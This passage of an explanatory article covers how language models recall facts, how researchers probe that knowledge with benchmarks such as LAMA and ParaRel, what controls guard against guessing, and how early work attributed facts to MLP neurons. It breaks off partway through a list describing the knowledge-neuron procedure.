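# Factual recall in language models: testing what a model knows, locating where it is stored, and editing it

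## How a language model completes a statement of fact

Factual recall is a language model's ability to supply true information about the world from what it learned in training, without a search engine or document. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". Seattle appears nowhere in the prompt, so the information has to come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

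Around 2019, researchers began measuring how well language models recall facts by turning database entries into fill-in-the-blank sentences and counting the right answers. They then looked inside the models for the computation that produces the answer, and tried to change single facts in the weights without retraining the whole model. This work is of practical interest because facts change and training texts contain mistakes. It also raises the more basic question of what it means for a network of numbers to store a fact. To follow the research, readers need to know roughly what happens between the prompt and the answer.

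### From prompt to probability

The models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind today's chat assistants. Research on factual recall often uses GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion in 28 layers. Both are small and old by 2026 standards, but anyone can download them and inspect every number they compute.

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for these two models). GPT-J splits the Space Needle prompt into nine tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". The last token of the subject's name, here "le", is called the last subject token, and much of the later research concerns what happens at this token.

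Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The layers update these vectors in turn. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state, so nine tokens and 28 layers give 252 hidden states for this one short prompt. For any single token the update is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

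where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(l) is the output of its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). The starting vector h(0) depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. A layer never replaces the old vector; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as a communication channel between layers: whatever one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

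Attention moves information between tokens. At the token "of", for example, an attention layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from "of" itself and from each earlier token. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Several units, called heads, do this in parallel. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that no other part of the transformer passes information between positions. For the vector at "of" to yield "Seattle", information about the Space Needle must therefore reach it through attention.

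In GPT-type models, attention runs only backwards, so the hidden states at "Space" would be the same if the next word were "Station". The first position where the model can have the whole name is "le". The hidden states there are also the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the building's city, height or architect, so anything the model retrieves at that position cannot depend on which of these facts is needed.

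The MLP works on one token at a time. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

m(l) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

Here x is the token's current vector, h(l−1) + a(l). The matrix W₁ maps it to a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ acts on each entry separately (in the simplest version it sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Without σ, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. Each entry of the long vector is a unit, or neuron. Its row in W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column in W₂ is what it adds to the hidden state. This resembles a lookup table in which W₁ matches patterns and W₂ holds the content, which is one reason researchers came to suspect that the MLP layers store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based their editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations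 in GPT* on a version of this idea, treating W₂ as a memory that returns a stored vector for a given input.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final token, "of", and computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

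These equations leave out constant terms and a rescaling step that matter little here. Models also vary the layout. GPT-J computes attention and MLP in parallel, so its MLP takes only h(l−1) as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists newer designs, including Llama 3, which adds a third matrix that gates the MLP's units, and DeepSeek-V3, which has sets of alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. These changes keep the running sum but complicate the meaning of a phrase like "the MLP weights of layer 12". Most of the classic experiments used models where that meaning was simple.

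### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The format comes from knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store millions of them. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe the usual test, which is to write the triple as a sentence, leave out the object, and check how highly the model ranks the right word for the gap. Researchers are interested in P(o | s, r), the probability of the object given the subject and the relation.

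This notation is a simplification. A model receives a string of words, and two strings that express the same subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle is in downtown", may give "Seattle" different probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model's knowledge of a triple over all paraphrases of the question and all wordings of the answer, though its experiments used one wording per question to limit computation. If an object is longer than one token, its probability is a product, so the probability of "New York" is that of "New" times that of "York" given "New". Some studies score only the first token. Many facts also do not fit the triple format. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) took its facts from running Wikipedia text and treated them as looser propositions,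 because the relations there can be multiple or complex.

### Left-to-right and masked models

The description so far applies to left-to-right models such as GPT, which predict each token from the text before it. Early tests of factual knowledge relied heavily on the other main type, the masked model, of which BERT is the best known. *BERT* (2018) describes training the model to predict randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides, an idea that goes back to the cloze test of the 1950s. This training prepares the model to complete fill-in-the-blank sentences. The blank can be anywhere, as in "____ is the city where the Space Needle stands", whereas a GPT-type model needs the object to come last.

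The difference also matters inside the model, because attention at "le" in BERT can draw on "city of", so retrieval there need not precede the question. Results from one type of model may therefore not hold for the other. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained both types on biographies of invented people and found that the BERT type could not learn to answer questions about them, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

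Other findings do seem to carry over. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that write text by filling in masked positions. Causal tracing, a method that restores single hidden states in a deliberately damaged run, identified the same MLP site at the last subject token as in left-to-right models. LLaDA is the stronger evidence, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, and may have inherited the site from it.

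### Four claims about one fact

"The model knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle" can mean at least four things:

- The model can state the fact.
- Some hidden state carries the fact during a run.
- Some particular weights store it.
- Changing certain weights changes what the model says about it.

People often move from one of these four claims to another, but each needs its own test. The evidence is either behavioural, meaning inputs and outputs only, or mechanistic, meaning measurements of hidden states and weights or interventions on them. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that intervenes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts measurement alone on a separate, "representational" level.) A recurring question in the subject is what each kind of evidence can show about each claim.

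Researchers can test whether a model can state a fact by asking it. This requires no access to the weights, so it works on closed commercial models, but the result depends on how the question is asked. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two asking for the object and two for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%.

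The same experiment gives some behavioural evidence about storage. If a model supplies an answer that is neither in the prompt nor easy to guess, its weights together must store enough to produce it, but the experiment doesn't show which weights are involved. Failure is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have worked. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training that rewarded correct answers helped models reliably produce facts they had previously produced only in rare attempts, without adding new knowledge.

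Allen-Zhu and Li ran a controlled experiment that separated storing a fact from stating it. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, a model could reproduce the text word for word and still score close to zero on the questions. Training on several rewordings of each biography raised the scores sharply. The weights had stored the facts in both cases, but with a single biography the model could recall them only when prompted with the original wording.

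To find out whether a hidden state carries a fact, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues trained one to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and compared it with scores based on the model's own output probabilities. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The probe's input included the candidate answer, so the test was closer to recognition than to recall. Even so, a hidden state can evidently carry information that never appears in the output.

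A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, but changing that unit's value would leave the output the same. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) discusses similar results from real language models. When researchers removed a grammatical property from the hidden states, the model's performance did not necessarily fall much, even where a probe had detected the property easily. Showing that a hidden state matters requires an intervention, which means changing the state during a run and checking whether the answer changes.

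To test the remaining claim, researchers alter some weights so that the model should say "Paris" instead of "Seattle", run it again, and check the original sentence, reworded prompts and unrelated facts. A successful edit does not prove that the altered weights had stored "Seattle". Hidden states are running sums, as the layer equation shows, so a new vector added at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute, wherever the old fact came from. Hase and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why edits succeed even at layers where the original fact does not appear to be stored, but they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

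## Testing which facts a model knows

### The LAMA probe

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), the benchmark from which most tests of factual recall derive. Filling a knowledge base from text normally takes a chain of programs that find names, match them to entities and classify the relations between them, and errors accumulate from one step to the next. Petroni and colleagues wanted to see how well querying a language model would work instead.

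Petroni and colleagues took the facts in LAMA from four sources. Google-RE is a set of facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. T-REx matches Wikidata triples to Wikipedia sentences, and LAMA takes up to 1,000 triples for each of 41 relations. ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions. LAMA uses 305 that make sense without the accompanying text, reworded as statements.

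LAMA has one handwritten template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, such as "X was born in Y". Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank produces a cloze prompt, a statement with one missing word. The model then ranks every token in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000 that all six tested models share. If each model used its own full vocabulary, those with larger vocabularies would have more wrong candidates to rank. LAMA leaves out any fact whose object is longer than one token.

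One item from T-REx shows how the scoring works. The triple is (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born in, Florence), so the prompt is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____." BERT-large, the 340-million-weight version of BERT, gives Rome and Florence about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. Rome is ahead by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures. Florence therefore ranks second, and the item scores 0 on precision at one (P@1), which gives a point only if the correct word comes first. It would score 1 on precision at ten. For "Adolphe Adam died in ____", the model gives 61% to Paris, the right answer, and 3% to London, so that item scores 1. For a relation r,

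P@1(r) = (facts of r whose correct object ranks first) / (all facts of r)

and the score for a set of facts is the average over its relations. Where a question has several correct objects, LAMA removes the others from the ranking before scoring the one it is testing.

| Source of facts | Facts | BERT-large, P@1 (%) | Always the most common object (%) | Specialized system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
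| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 (relation extractor) |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 (relation extractor) |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | none |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | none | 37.5 (DrQA) |

The relation extractor pulls triples out of sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia sentences that express the test facts, along with the entities the names referred to. DrQA searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and extracts an answer from them. BERT-large had only its weights, so it was a surprise in 2019 that it came close to the extractor on T-REx. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as "shares a border with". The correct word was among its top ten predictions in about 60% of T-REx items.

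Petroni and colleagues described these scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because they tried only one template per relation and another might have worked better. Some of the recorded errors support this view. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, and the item counted as a failure. The answer "Labour" for the Australian Labor Party also counted as a failure.

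Scores can also be too high. The column for the most common object shows that a program with no information about any subject could reach 22% on T-REx, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large did better when its training text mentioned the object often, but not when it mentioned the subject often, as one would expect if some of the right answers were simply common words. Later researchers tried to draw out facts that LAMA missed and to discount answers that the model could have guessed.

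### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, generated up to 40 prompts per relation in two ways. They collected Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words linking them. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They then used Wikidata facts that were not in the test to find which prompts worked best.

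With the best single prompt for each relation, BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 39.4% on T-REx. Combining prompts raised it to 43.9%. The combined score of an object o is a weighted sum

score(o) = w₁ log P(o | s, t₁) + … + w_T log P(o | s, t_T)

where t₁ to t_T are the prompts for the relation and Jiang and colleagues fit the weights w on the separate facts. Because the sum uses logarithms, an object that one heavily weighted prompt makes very improbable drops out. If they counted a fact as known whenever any one of the prompts produced it, the figure was 56.1%, though this also rewards lucky hits.

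Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in Y position" with "plays at Y position" gained 23 points for that relation, and replacing "X is affiliated with the Y religion" with "X who converted to Y" gained 60. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) explain the religion result. Wikidata lists religions as nouns ("Islam"), while the original template calls for an adjective ("Islamic"), so BERT lost points for the form of its answers.

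Adolphs and colleagues placed worked examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer was expected. Given only "Rodmarton is a ____", BERT-large predicts "farmer" and "businessman". When "Nantmor is a village" comes first, it assigns a probability of 75.5% to the correct answer, "village". Ten examples with similar subjects raised its T-REx score from about 32% to 44.8%, without any search for paraphrases of the question. On Google-RE, however, examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

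Examples may not help a model recall anything. The Nantmor example contains the answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured separately how much examples help a model choose the right type of object (a city rather than a year) and the right object within that type. They found that almost all of the gain came from choosing the right type. Among candidates of that type, adding examples changed the rank of the correct answer at random.

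The same doubt applies with more force to prompts that researchers train. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few free vectors v around the subject, where the words of the template would be, and adjusts them by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. For each relation it minimizes

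L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | s, v)

over a training set D of about 800 facts. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 31.1% on T-REx with the handwritten templates and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. If a prompt only helps the model retrieve what it already has, the lower bound on its knowledge has risen by 17.5 points. If the training has put information about the answers into the prompt, it has not.

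Zhong and colleagues tested this with controls. They first trained a simple word-counting classifier (naive Bayes) on the training facts, without a language model. It got 24.6% of the test facts right, although none of them appeared in its training set. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that the maker of a BMW M Coupe is BMW. Next they trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which contains no factual knowledge. The trained prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the network predict the most common object. Prompts made of real words can have the same effect. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for effective word sequences, had produced "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" for the relation "position held", and BERT-base completed it with "bishop" for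 every subject in the test.

They then split the test set into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if either the naive Bayes classifier or a BERT retrained after its weights or word vectors were randomized could predict it from the training data, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy (10,546) (%) | Hard (23,493) (%) | All facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
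| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and under 9 on the hard ones, so most of the improvement came on facts that could be guessed. The gain on hard facts is better evidence of recall, though Zhong and colleagues caution that a better classifier might predict some of those too. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* changed how researchers interpret such results. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, advises checking any optimized prompt against the distribution of answers in the test set and the model's training text.

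### Asking the same thing in different words

One can also test how often a model's answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Unlike the search for the best wording, this needs no training facts, so it avoids the problem that Zhong and colleagues found. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this, ParaRel, with 328 hand-checked templates for 38 relations, about nine per relation. For a relation with n templates, each subject yields n(n−1)/2 pairs of prompts, and consistency is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. Elazar and colleagues measured it only for relations with a single correct object, and let the model choose only among objects that occur with the relation, such as places for a birthplace.

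Even on this easier task, BERT-large gave matching answers to only 61.1% of pairs. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a ____-born person" with Luxembourg. Consistency ranged from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by".

The share of facts that BERT-large knows depends on what one means by knowing, which measurement alone can't settle. With the original LAMA templates, it got 48.1% right (more than in LAMA itself because the list of candidates was shorter). It answered at least one wording correctly for 65.7% of facts, and every wording for 29.5%. The stricter figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the model as a database, since the 65.7% includes facts that the model got right with only one lucky prompt.

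A model can answer consistently without knowing the fact. A program that always names the most common object is perfectly consistent, and BERT-large wrongly attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. Still, consistency and correct answers tend to occur together. Consistency was 65.2% when at least one template produced the right answer and 48.1% when none did.

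Elazar and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency by training BERT-base with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different wordings. They trained it on three relations and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%, so the model could learn something general about paraphrase, but most of the inconsistency remained. They also found that the last-layer hidden states at the blank grouped mainly by template and much less by subject. The state for "The capital of France is" was more similar to the state for "The capital of Peru is" than to the state for another question about the capital of France.

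### Controls against guessing

A model can guess a fact from the subject's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT-base on the native languages of French actors. The model was right about Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. These errors suggest that it was guessing from the names, so its correct answer for Marais is weak evidence that it had learned his native language.

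To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed such questions from LAMA with two filters. The first deletes a triple if the object is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". It removed 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applies to relations such as nationality, birthplace and native language. It has BERT complete a prompt like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____" for each part of a person's name, and deletes the triple if the correct answer is among the top three. The remaining set is called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after the second. The filters are strict, and some of the deleted answers may not have been guesses, since BERT may well have learned the native language of some people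 whose names also reveal it.

A prompt can also suggest an answer without naming a subject. Cao and colleagues masked the subject as well as the object, giving BERT-large only "____ was born in ____", and recorded its probabilities for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of the model's answers to the full prompts. Including the subject moved the model away from a default answer, in many cases only slightly.

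This is hard to see on LAMA because its correct answers are unevenly distributed too. The five most common objects of a relation cover 48% of its facts on average. Cao and colleagues therefore built a second test set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every object equally frequent within its relation, so that the top five objects cover under 8% of the facts. BERT-large's predictions were almost as concentrated on WIKI-UNI, where its five most common answers made up 52% of its predictions, against 58% on LAMA. Its score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

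This also casts doubt on the prompt searches. Across handwritten, mined and automatically searched prompts, the score rose as the prompt's default answers came closer to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. On the test of where people work, the mined prompt "X was born in Y" scored 40%, while the accurate "X used to work in Y" scored 11%. The higher-scoring prompt is about birthplace, but its default answers happen to fit the distribution of correct answers.

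Cao and colleagues conclude that masked models like BERT are not reliable sources of facts. Their results also allow a milder reading, because the subject clearly contributes something to accuracy. On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large scored almost ten times the roughly 1.7% it would get by always naming the most common object. Some of that advantage may come from names that hint at the answer, which WIKI-UNI does not remove. Part of the drop from LAMA may be due to obscure objects rather than guessing, because a set with equally frequent objects contains more of them.

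*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested whether models respond to what a prompt means by inserting "not" into LAMA's statements and comparing the answers. A model that understood the sentence should change its answer, but for many-to-one relations in T-REx, BERT-large kept the same top answer 45% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older type of language model, kept it 89% of the time. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of 61% as the completion of "Birds can ____" and 74% as the completion of "Birds cannot ____".

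The test is a little unfair, because a statement like "X was not born in ____" has thousands of true completions and the model must choose one. So Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It reproduced about 90% of its training sentences but correctly completed only about 20% of new ones, even though these followed from the training sentences (if someone is good, they are not bad). The rarity of "not" in ordinary text therefore cannot fully explain the errors on negated statements. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, the same model classified new sentences perfectly.

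In their other experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ____", to which BERT-large answered "talk". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly without the extra word, so the word caused every error. For many-to-one relations in T-REx, a random word caused errors on 22% of questions. A word that would be correct for some other subject caused errors on 48%, and a word that the model already ranked as a plausible answer caused errors on 60%. The model still failed on 41% when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", separated the plausible word from the question. On the birthplaces in Google-RE, a plausible wrong city caused errors in 99.5% of cases.

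Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT answers by matching the prompt to similar sentences rather than recalling learned facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes a related hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues that the model may pick, from among words of the right type, the word whose vector is closest to the subject's. The misleading-word result does not require either explanation. A word in the prompt can lead the model to a wrong answer even if the fact is stored, and the same model had answered correctly before the misleading word was added.

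### Model size, frequency and competing text

BERT dates from 2018, and recall has improved greatly since then. Recent studies can therefore ask what makes one model recall more than another. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. Automatic software checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference against databases, adding points for matches and subtracting them for contradictions, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Such answers are much harder to get right by guessing than a country of birth. For 16 models with known sizes between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the average score for a topic followed

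quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. It is steepest in the middle, so extra size or extra training text helps most when a model gets about half of the material right, and has little effect on topics that it knows very well or hardly at all. In the middle range, a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher. Within the Llama family, a model ten times as large scored about 0.22 higher.

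Smith and colleagues motivate the curve as follows. A model learns far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the vectors for different concepts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up some of the others as noise. Two random vectors in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less noise. A concept that appears more often in the training text has a stronger signal. Recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the noise, and the logarithm of their ratio is a sum like the one in the formula. The argument rests on several assumptions that the experiment could not check, and Smith and colleagues say that the data are consistent with this form but do not rule out others.

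The fit explains 60% of the variance across the 16 models (R² = 0.599), and 74–94% within single families of only three to six models each. The other 22 models included reasoning models, models that use only part of their weights at a time, and commercial models of unknown size, so the size term could not be applied to all of them in the same way. But across all 38 models, recall was better on topics with a larger literature. One weakness is that S is only a stand-in for training text. A topic with more publications has more text about each well-known paper, but also more papers to choose from.

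Misleading words in the prompt remain a problem for newer models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models, ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across six relations, larger models gave the stored answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers). For capitals, 17 of the 31 models also gave the stored answer more often when the country was one that texts mention often. This effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. They may have been trained on so much text that even facts about rarely mentioned countries are firmly stored, or the frequency estimates, which came from a general word list, may not match their training data.

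Fouilhé and colleagues also measured recall without any false statement, for all relations and models. This baseline rose from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and reached 78% for the best Ministral. It helps to interpret the conflict results. Small models nearly always repeated the false statement about who wrote a book, but they could not name the author without it either, so there was no stored answer to override. Most models did know capitals, but in many cases they still repeated the false statement.

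Whether a model gave its stored answer or the false one in the prompt depended heavily on wording. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it in many models from other families. BERT is evidently not the only model whose answers vary with wording, at least when the prompt contains a competing answer.

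### Recognizing an answer without producing it

All these tests ask the model to produce an answer. People often recognize a name that they could not have recalled, and language models show a similar difference. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call it the generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*. To measure generation, they ask for the object ("What is the capital of France?"). To measure verification, they offer a candidate and ask whether it is correct. If a share α of the candidates is false, the verification score is

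V = (1 − α) · P("yes" | true candidate) + α · P("no" | false candidate)

They mostly set α to 0.5, so a model that accepts every candidate scores 50%. The choice of false candidates affects how hard the test is, since "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

Researchers can't tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them after every pass through the data. All eight learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and for a while some models verified facts well above chance but could generate almost none of them. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not reflect this gap. When training continued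 on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed first, and their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues then retrained the models on a changed version of each fact. When asked to produce the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Someone who edits a model and tests only which answer it produces would therefore mistake a partial update for a complete one.

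For commercial models, they used facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded, showed the same sequence. The models could neither produce nor verify the least-covered facts, could only verify those with more coverage, and could do both for well-covered facts. Lottery numbers did not reach the last stage for any year. LAMA would have given a zero both to facts a model could neither produce nor verify and to facts it could verify but not produce.

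Some of a model's knowledge does not show in the probabilities it assigns to answers. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked answers better than those probabilities did, call this hidden knowledge. It limits the common method of sampling many answers and selecting the best one, because the right answer may never be sampled. For some of the questions they tested, it did not appear in 1,000 attempts.

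### What asking cannot settle

Two models may reach the same score in different ways. In *E-BERT*, Poerner and colleagues compared ordinary BERT-base with a version that replaces the tokens of an entity's name with a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This version cannot use the name's spelling to guess the answer. On the full test, ordinary BERT-base scored 29.2% and the modified version 29.1%. Without the questions in which the entity's name hints at the answer, ordinary BERT-base fell to 20.2% and the modified version to 28.2%.

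Filters like this work on averages and do not show how a model arrived at a particular answer, even a correct one. Zhong and colleagues point out that BERT may name the right city because it is the most common answer for the relation, because a word in the subject's name suggests it, or because BERT has information about that person, and that the output is the same in each case. The difference matters when researchers try to trace an answer through the network, and some have since traced recalled and guessed answers separately.

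Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. For about a third of the facts in ParaRel, BERT-large failed with every template, and Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that it has not stored much of T-REx. Fouilhé and colleagues read a score of zero on book authors as a sign that small models lack the facts. Both may well be right, but another wording, a yes-or-no question, or a question that starts from the object might have succeeded. No number of failed questions can prove that a fact is absent, because a further question might still show that it was accessible.

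At the end of *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong and colleagues hoped for research into how a network's parameters store information about entities and how a prompt retrieves it. Researchers had to look inside the models to study this, and the individual units of the MLP layers were among the first parts they examined.

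## Attributing facts to single neurons

One can also write the MLP formula, m = W₂ σ(W₁ x), as a sum over the layer's n units:

m = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(k_n·x) v_n

where kᵢ is row i of W₁ and vᵢ is column i of W₂. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this sum as a memory. Each row is a key that responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching column is a value that pushes the prediction toward certain words. The number σ(kᵢ·x), the unit's activation, sets how much of the value the layer adds. If this reading is right, a fact might sit in one key and its value, and researchers could find it by examining units one at a time.

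### What keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 units per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer, ran the training text through the model, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Patterns in the lower nine layers mostly concerned wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while those in the higher layers mostly concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows.

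The finding that every key was interpretable is weaker than it sounds, because only one person annotated each key and saw only the texts that activated it most. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, used automatic tests on newer models to compare MLP units with the features of sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. One test trains a classifier to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 87.6% with the MLP units and 87.9% with the autoencoder's features. But a version of the model with random weights reached 83.7%, so a high score on this test is little evidence of what the units have learned.

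Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying each one by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into word scores. They then checked whether the top-scoring word matched the word that followed the text with the highest activation. The two words almost never matched in layers 1–10. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low.

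A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single unit. When it did match a unit's top word, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. None of this work tested facts directly. It suggested that MLP layers could store them, but also that most predictions draw on many units at once.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

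Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the units behind particular facts. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 units, and measured activations at the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ____". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write several prompts for the fact. Dai and colleagues used the ParaRel templates for 34 relations.
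2. For each prompt, compute an attribution score for every unit.
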